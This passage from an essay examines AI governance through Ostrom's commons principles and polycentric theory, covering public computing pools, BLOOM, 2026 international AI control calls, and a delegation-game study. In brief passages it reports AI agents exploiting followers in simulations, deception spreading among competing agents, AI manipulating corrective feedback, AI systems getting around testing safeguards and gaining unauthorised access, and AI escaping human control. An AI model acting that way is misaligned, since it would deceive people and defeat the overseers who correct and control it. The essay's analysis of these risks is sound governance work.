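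### Who sets the rules for public computers?

Public computing pools are the largest institutions on the list, and the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a good test case for the principles. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much American research, began it as a pilot in January 2024. Agencies and companies lend computers, data and models, and researchers and teachers apply to use them. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

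The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reported that it is becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure. In September NSF announced $35 million over five years for an operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center and a partner in Texas. MeriTalk noted that earlier in the year senators had reintroduced a bill to formally establish the resource.

NAIRR does well on boundaries, since it serves American researchers and educators and offers them a defined set of resources. It also does well on nesting, since NSF plans for the national centre to coordinate with the organisations that supply the machines and with state and regional hubs. However, the people who benefit are mostly not the ones who contribute. Fourteen other agencies and 28 private partners joined NSF in the pilot, while most users only receive computing time, though some can offer datasets.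 In this respect, NAIRR is more like a public library than an irrigation system maintained by the farmers who use it.

Monitoring computer use is easier than monitoring a forest, because a computer can log every hour of use. But the operations centre answers to an NSF office, whereas the best-supported principle in Cox and colleagues' review was that monitors should be users or answer to them. Graduated sanctions would be easy to introduce, because an administrator can reduce a careless team's hours before closing its account. The centre will also run feedback channels, which can reveal a dispute, but somebody still has to settle it.

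Garrido-Merchán stresses that NAIRR is weak on collective choice. He calls it a "quasi-commons" because administrators decide who is eligible and how much each team gets. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which sets rules for the new centre, gives users a little more say by requiring a User Forum whose members elect a chair and a board. But the centre decides the forum's initial structure, and NSF and other federal agencies still set the vision, goals and requirements for the whole resource.

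Garrido-Merchán would go further and consider an elected board to allocate computing time, or a council of the institutions that use it. But taxpayers fund the resource, and established laboratories might favour themselves over newcomers if they controlled the allocation. A mixed board would be closer to what happened in West Basin, where the pumpers negotiated quotas under a court's supervision.

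Europe's counterpart is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the European Union and participating states pool supercomputers. A 2024 amendment let it run "AI factories", computing centres for AI training. Bonini (2026) reported that a further amendment extends its work to much larger "gigafactories" from 20 January 2026. The EU can own a share of their computing time and redistribute it to European startups, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026).

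EuroHPC is strongly nested, with national centres under an EU-wide body. Council of the EU documents describe new voting rules for EuroHPC's Governing Board, but these concern the votes of participating states. A startup that receives computing time benefits from this arrangement but has no evident part in making its rules.

### BLOOM and the limits of open weights

The collaboration that built BLOOM came closer to self-government. BigScience, an open group of researchers, released this multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters in 2022. The group trained it on a French public supercomputer and published the weights under a "Responsible AI License" that sets conditions on how they can be used. Garrido-Merchán rates such collaborations strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring.

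Garrido-Merchán also points to BLOOM's carbon footprint. Researchers estimate that the electricity that directly powered the final training run produced about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and that the total was about 50 tonnes with manufacturing and overheads. The estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, is about 552 tonnes. Garrido-Merchán attributes part of this gap to governance, but he also cites research in which the choice of hardware, location and model design changed such footprints a hundredfold or more. The collaboration can take credit for measuring and publishing BLOOM's footprint, but not necessarily for the gap.

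BLOOM showed that an open group could build a large model once, but the group did not own the supercomputer and needed a public body to grant it time. Another group would need a much bigger grant to train a much bigger model, so the commons would again depend on a decision made outside it.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued more broadly in 2024 that many AI systems described as open are closed in substance. A company may publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret, and outsiders may lack the computing power to build a rival. They can then use the model but not reproduce it, and the company keeps its power. Developers' scores on a transparency index in 2023 and 2024 support this criticism, as they were lowest for data, the labour behind the data, and computing.

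Garrido-Merchán accepts this point. He treats open weights as an entry condition and reserves the word "commons" for cases where people also govern the data, computing, documentation and energy together. This answers the criticism that the label is misleading, but very few models would qualify, and the proposal becomes mainly a plan for institutions that do not yet exist.

### Users without a boundary, and harm to outsiders

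The irrigators Ostrom studied knew who shared their canal, but a popular AI model may have users in every country, with no common language or legislature. As early as 2003, Hess and Ostrom contrasted the small resources and clear boundaries of Ostrom's earlier cases with the "fuzzy boundaries" and diverse users of information. In 2007, they wrote that whether the design principles apply to anything as large and complex as the knowledge commons was "a question for further research."

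One reply is to draw the boundary around the people who change the resource, not those who only use it. Anyone may run the Linux operating system, for instance, but only approved changes enter its core program, the kernel. This works because an extra user takes nothing away from the others. But it leaves most people who depend on the resource without a say, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of collective choice.

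The boundary matters even more when a model harms people who never used it, such as the victim of a fraud committed with its help. Hardin's arithmetic from the pasture shows why good self-government may not protect them. Suppose a developer saves *c* by skipping a safety test, which adds an expected harm *h* spread evenly over *n* parties, including the developer. Acting alone, the developer skips the test whenever *c* is greater than its own share of the harm, *h*/*n*.

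If *m* developers form a commons and act in their joint interest, they will forbid the shortcut only if their own share of the harm, *mh*/*n*, exceeds the saving. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the harm, the group will permit any shortcut whose saving exceeds a tenth of the total harm it causes. Outsiders are then worse off even if members monitor each other perfectly and never break a rule.

Garrido-Merchán discusses five ways in which an AI commons can fail: false openness, dependence on scarce computers, free riding, the energy used to compete at scale, and the burden of running the institution. He doesn't discuss harm to outsiders, apart from the carbon footprint. He does cite Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who in 2024 found only weak evidence that open weights added much to the most commonly cited risks of misuse, but they were judging much weaker models than today's.

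The school's own remedy would be nesting, which places the group under a larger body that gives outsiders a voice and can overrule the group. West Basin's pumpers, for example, were subject to a court. For a model used worldwide, the larger body would have to operate across borders. Whether that requires a single central institution is a separate dispute.

### Negative commons and AI risk

Some writers also describe negative commons, in which people share a burden, such as polluted soil, and must limit what each person adds to it. Hardin described such a case, in which polluters dump waste in a river. In *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*, Zhou and Ianchenko (2026) used two cases from computing to ask whether Ostrom's eight principles apply to such burdens.

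Their example of success is the Linux kernel, where the shared burden is faulty or malicious code. Community members called maintainers, each in charge of one part of the kernel, review every proposed change and pass the good ones up a chain that ends with Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator. Zhou and Ianchenko read 53 email threads from 2025 in which a maintainer had rejected a change. In 22 of them the maintainer suggested a fix, and in 12 the objection concerned bad faith. Penalties rise from criticism to bans. In 2021 the project banned everyone with a University of Minnesota email address after researchers there deliberately submitted bugs.

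The other case is electronic waste. The world produced about 62 million tonnes of it in 2022. The Basel Convention, a treaty with 191 parties, regulates shipments of this waste across borders, but exporters evade it by labelling waste as used goods. The treaty classes shipments as legal or illegal, with nothing in between, and has no enforcement body. Zhou and Ianchenko found better results in Brazil and the Netherlands, where the people involved negotiated or reviewed the rules locally. They conclude that the eight principles are also associated with success in managing negative commons.

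Two cases that differ in so many ways cannot establish this. Zhou and Ianchenko judged Linux a success largely because so many servers and supercomputers run it, and did not count the bugs that reviewers missed. They also chose threads about rejected changes, which show the reviewers at their most vigilant.

Zhou and Ianchenko do not discuss AI risk, and the comparison fits some AI risks better than others. It works best where many people each add a little to a burden and a group controls what gets in, such as when people submit faulty machine-written code to a shared software project. An employer has similar control over AI agents inside a firm. Harré (2025) models that setting in *From Firms to Computation*, treating Ostrom's principles as rules that change payoffs so that people and AI agents cooperate, although his argument is mainly theoretical.

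It works much less well for a company that releases a dangerous model, because the company doesn't need the approval of a maintainer whom other developers trust. Graduated sanctions also assume that a first offence does limited damage, so that a mild penalty can correct the offender before serious harm is done. If one release could cause a catastrophe, the group has to prevent it, because a small fine afterwards is useless. Some people want certain AI systems never to be built, and Zhou and Ianchenko leave open whether the principles help when the aim is to stop producing something entirely.

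## Should authority over AI be spread among many centres?

Shackelford and Dockery, researchers at the Ostrom Workshop, took up this question early in *Governing AI* (2019). They observed that state, national and international regulators were all considering rules for AI, with little sense of how their efforts could build on one another. They looked to polycentric governance for ways to connect these efforts, especially among the United States, the European Union and China, and paid special attention to self-driving cars. Cars are an easy case for divided authority because a state that licenses unsafe ones mostly endangers people on its own roads, whereas an AI model released in one country can do harm in all the others.

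### Lessons from trade and environmental treaties

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares central and divided authority more fully, drawing on the history of international organisations. A central body has more power. The World Trade Organization became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. Nobody had similar authority over the environmental treaties, and some worked against others. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged industry to protect the ozone layer by switching to hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct the problem.

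A single body also costs less to run and to take part in. Poor countries and campaign groups cannot send people to every meeting of a dozen organisations, and each organisation has to hire its own AI experts, who are scarce.

One argument for spreading authority, however, is that central bodies are slow to set up. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 per cent cut. A single institution also means lobbyists have only one body to influence, though a scattered system favours those who can afford to attend every forum.

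Cihon and colleagues also worried that central institutions are brittle. If one body handles many issues and fails, it may discredit better proposals that come later, whereas a scattered system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once. Strict rules also keep powerful states from joining, while rules weak enough to attract them achieve little. For example, negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement included few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

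Cihon and colleagues did not pick a side. They thought a well-designed central body could help, called a bad one "a fate worse than fragmentation", and recommended watching whether the existing bodies conflicted, coordinated and filled gaps. Their examples show that each of these effects can happen, but are weaker evidence about which is most common, because they chose the examples to illustrate the arguments.

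### The 2026 dispute over a global institution

In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland were listed first among the signatories to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

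This body would be more modest than the phrase "global regulator" suggests. The signatories don't propose letting it order a company to stop, so it would be more like the top layer of a nested system than a central body with final authority.

Even so, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed, along with the European Commission, but that the countries that matter most had not: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. On the same day, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). China is less hostile, and *Are global controls needed for AI?* (Irish Times, 2026) describes it as not opposed to international oversight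 within the UN. Cihon and colleagues warned in 2020 that the states leading in AI might be the most averse to global regulation, and the American position fits that warning.

The UN already has a forum in which every country can take part. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and civil society in Geneva in July 2026. Their next session is in May 2027, a long gap for a technology that changes every few months.

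Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, replied in October to the Nordic-led call, which more than 30 countries had signed by then. He considers its demands for testing, common standards and incident reports essential but is sceptical of the proposed institution. The urgent problem, he argues, is that governments lack the expertise to check what AI companies tell them. He would build that expertise in many countries and connect it in a network.

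His precedent is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One body develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks, and another organisation coordinates critical identifiers. Internet security also came to be handled by many organisations. In 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was chaotic. A coordination centre followed, but it did not become a world authority. Separate teams formed for different networks, sectors and countries, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let them share what they learned.

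Komaitis envisions a network of AI safety and evaluation institutes that can compare and reproduce each other's results. An evaluator in Nairobi may notice failures in local languages that one in Silicon Valley misses. The network would need shared testing standards, accreditation, secure channels for sensitive information and controlled access to the models.

Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. His analogy is also weaker because network operators have a strong reason to follow the internet's protocols, since they cannot connect to other networks otherwise, while a developer that ignores a safety standard can still sell its model. The institutes could discover that a model is dangerous, but a government would have to make the developer act on that finding. Komaitis and the Nordic-led group therefore agree on more than his title implies. They disagree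 mainly about who should verify compliance and who should act when a model crosses a threshold.

### Governing people, and agents, who disagree about values

Polycentric governance has also entered the debate about alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people want. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one set of values, and prefer to treat moral disagreement as permanent. They argue that societies hold together because institutions such as courts, legislatures and customs let people live with those who disagree with them, so it is a mistake to look for a single set of human values to build into AI.

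Leibo and colleagues propose four design principles. AI systems should take account of the context in which they operate; communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use; those systems should keep adapting to feedback; and governance should be polycentric. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, even if the same model runs both. They would therefore divide decisions about acceptable behaviour among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with a defined role.

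They expect some people and some AI systems to seek power no matter what anyone does. They think the main danger is that one actor or a tight coalition gains overwhelming power. They would put more effort into institutions that prevent this and less into perfecting the motives of any single system.

Leibo and colleagues say that much of the thinking about alignment, particularly in the community around the online forum LessWrong, assumes moral convergence. Readers from that community objected that this misdescribes them. Many of them think an intelligent agent can have any goals, so they don't expect intelligence to lead to a shared morality. They worry that nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI respect even a bare minimum, such as not killing people. One author replied that any attempt to identify what human values have in common depends on the judgement of someone within a particular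 culture.

The readers' worry seems justified. Institutions restrain only those they can monitor and punish, which leaves a gap in the case for polycentric governance but doesn't refute it. Leibo and colleagues consider that an AI system might manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct it. They answer that people should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when something tries to manipulate them. Such mechanisms would be good to have, but building them may be as hard as alignment itself.

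Ruan (2026) raises a nearly opposite objection in *Governance by Design*, which studies open networks where AI agents with different owners find each other and interact without a central coordinator. Ruan argues that Ostrom's framework assumes stable shared values, which these agents lack, but still considers the two approaches complementary. In one such network, the OpenClaw ecosystem, Ruan looked for 64 functions that a viable society supposedly needs and found at most 19 per cent of them. The functions come from a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, so the figure means little to anyone who doubts that theory.

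The West Basin settlement partly answers Ruan, since competitors reached it out of a shared interest in the groundwater and had a court to enforce it. But AI agents might not share even an interest like that. Ruan cites research in which deception spread as a winning strategy among competing agents. Such agents would treat the rules as obstacles to get around. To deter them, penalties would have to fall on their owners, or the agents themselves would need something to lose.

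### How group size affects a leader's honesty

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how finely authority should be divided. In the model, people form groups and hand their decisions to a leader. Large groups save money because their members share a fixed cost, but the leader of a large group loses less when one member leaves and so has less reason to treat each member well.

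Suppose running a group costs 12 per round, split equally among its members, including the leader. Every member except the leader also loses 6 per round from giving up control. Someone on their own pays the full 12. In a group of two, the follower pays 6 and loses 6, so joining only breaks even, but it becomes more attractive as the group grows.

The leader can exploit a follower, taking 1 from them each round. Membership is binding for *L* rounds. After that, the exploited follower leaves with probability 0.5 and nobody replaces them. The game continues after each round with probability 0.9. If one member leaves, the leader's share of the cost rises by

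12/(*m* − 1) − 12/*m* = 12/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

Exploitation earns the leader 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² and so on for *L* rounds, which adds up to (1 − 0.9^*L*)/0.1. The expected loss is the rise in cost, multiplied by the 0.5 chance that the follower leaves and by 0.9^*L*/0.1, which counts all the later rounds. The leader has no reason to exploit anyone as long as

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ 6 × 0.9^*L*/(1 − 0.9^*L*).

With one round of lock-in the right-hand side is 54, and with five rounds it is about 8.7.

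| Group size | Each member's share of the cost | Leader's expected loss, one-round lock-in (gain: 1.00) | Leader's expected loss, five-round lock-in (gain: 4.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 5.90 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 2.95 |
| 7 | 1.71 | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 1.50 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

If followers can leave after one round, the threat of leaving keeps leaders honest in groups of up to seven, so 30 people need at least five groups. If followers have to stay for five rounds, the limit is three, and 30 people need at least ten groups. A follower in a group of seven gains 4.29 more per round than someone alone, while a follower in a group of three gains only 2 more, so the longer commitment reduces the benefit of cooperating by more than half.

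Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, reputation, legal penalties or followers leaving together could keep larger groups honest. A more basic limit for AI governance is that nobody can leave the reach of a dangerous AI system, whereas leaving protects a state from a badly run institution or a customer from a bad provider. The groups in the model also share no rules, so they fall short of polycentric governance as Vincent Ostrom understood it.

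Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had AI agents play the game. They ran ten simulations, each with 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two language models they used. Five simulations began with all the agents under one leader, and five began with every agent alone. With the values they chose for the simulations, the theory allowed accountable groups of 3 to 7. Exploited followers always left, though they might later get a chance to return.

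At least two groups of that size existed at once in 117 of the 200 periods. But the groups didn't last. They grew as agents tried to save on costs, some reaching 14 members, and broke up after their leaders exploited followers. After the first period, followers were exploited 53 per cent of the time in the simulations that began with one leader and 42 per cent of the time in those where agents began alone. Leaders captured 92 per cent of the gains from cooperation in the simulations where agents began alone. Followers as a group ended up worse off than if they had never joined in the simulations that began with one leader.

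The larger model, GPT-6 Sol, then considered 1,988 of the decisions Luna's leaders had faced. Sol chose to exploit additional followers in 42 per cent of them and Luna in 32 per cent. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its written explanations more often mentioned that new or returning members would replace those who left, in which case leaving would hardly punish the leader.

The simulations are a small and rather harsh test. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own payoff, Sol never ran a society of its own, and the agents could not talk to one another or make rules. Communication and self-chosen fines helped most in Elinor Ostrom's laboratory games, so the simulations mainly show what happens when leaving is the only remedy. They don't show that AI agents are incapable of self-government.

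### Learning from failure when a failure may be final

Supporters of polycentric governance often argue that many centres can try different policies and learn from one another's mistakes. This works only if mistakes stay local and people survive to learn from them. The internet recovered from the Morris worm, which did a lot of damage, and security teams founded a forum two years later. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped someone start a devastating pandemic, there might be no such chance to recover and learn.

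The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* accepts the premise of this objection. It warns of engineered pandemics and predicts that meaningful human control of AI will become increasingly difficult to keep in the coming years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, comes closer to making the whole argument. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, describes his comparison with the Cold War, when rival powers accepted that they had to manage a shared existential risk. He called for a multilateral system with independent oversight to manage AI risks.

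A single failure in a scattered system may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even though, as Cihon and colleagues point out, the whole system fails only when all its parts do. Suppose five countries each have a developer with a catastrophically flawed model, and each country's regulator has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the flaw. If each regulator checks only its own developer, the chance that at least one model gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The risk is higher if developers can choose the most lenient country.

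A single global regulator with the same error rate would do no better, because it would be the only check on all five models. The large improvement comes from overlap. If all five regulators examine every model and any of them can block it, a flawed model has a 1 in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) of getting through. This is a better argument for many centres than learning from failure, because overlapping checks work before anything has gone wrong.

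Five regulators who each have a veto will also block more harmless models, and states would have to agree to give one another that power. The calculation also depends on regulators making different mistakes. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues warn that formally independent centres may behave alike if they run on similar AI models. Evaluators who all rely on one set of tests could likewise miss the same problems, although common testing standards make results easier to compare.

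Learning from failure still has some value if smaller failures come first. Signatories of the Nordic-led call pointed out that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Regulators can learn from such incidents if companies report them, but the first catastrophe may not resemble earlier incidents.

The best reply is probably a mixed design, in which a few minimum rules apply everywhere and many bodies decide the rest. The red-lines campaign seeks such minimum rules. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*, more than 200 people had signed by its launch, and they wanted governments to agree on the limits by the end of 2026. Leibo and colleagues could accept some rules like these, because they grant that people with very different values may still condemn extreme acts such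 as war crimes. Cihon and colleagues suggested a flexible framework organisation with a separate agreement for each issue, so that a state could join some agreements without joining all.

Nine governments and nine companies adopted a partly mixed arrangement in November 2026, in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They state that no single country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of AI. They promise a common framework for evaluating models, with national authorities setting or recognising the safety standards. Developers also promise to maintain ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. The signatories commit only to exploring whether a permanent mechanism for sharing incident reports would help.

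*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained about the Paris Call's lack of enforcement. The agreement contains no penalty for a signatory that breaks a promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although the United States did not, so companies can join such an arrangement when their government refuses. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are not among the signatories.
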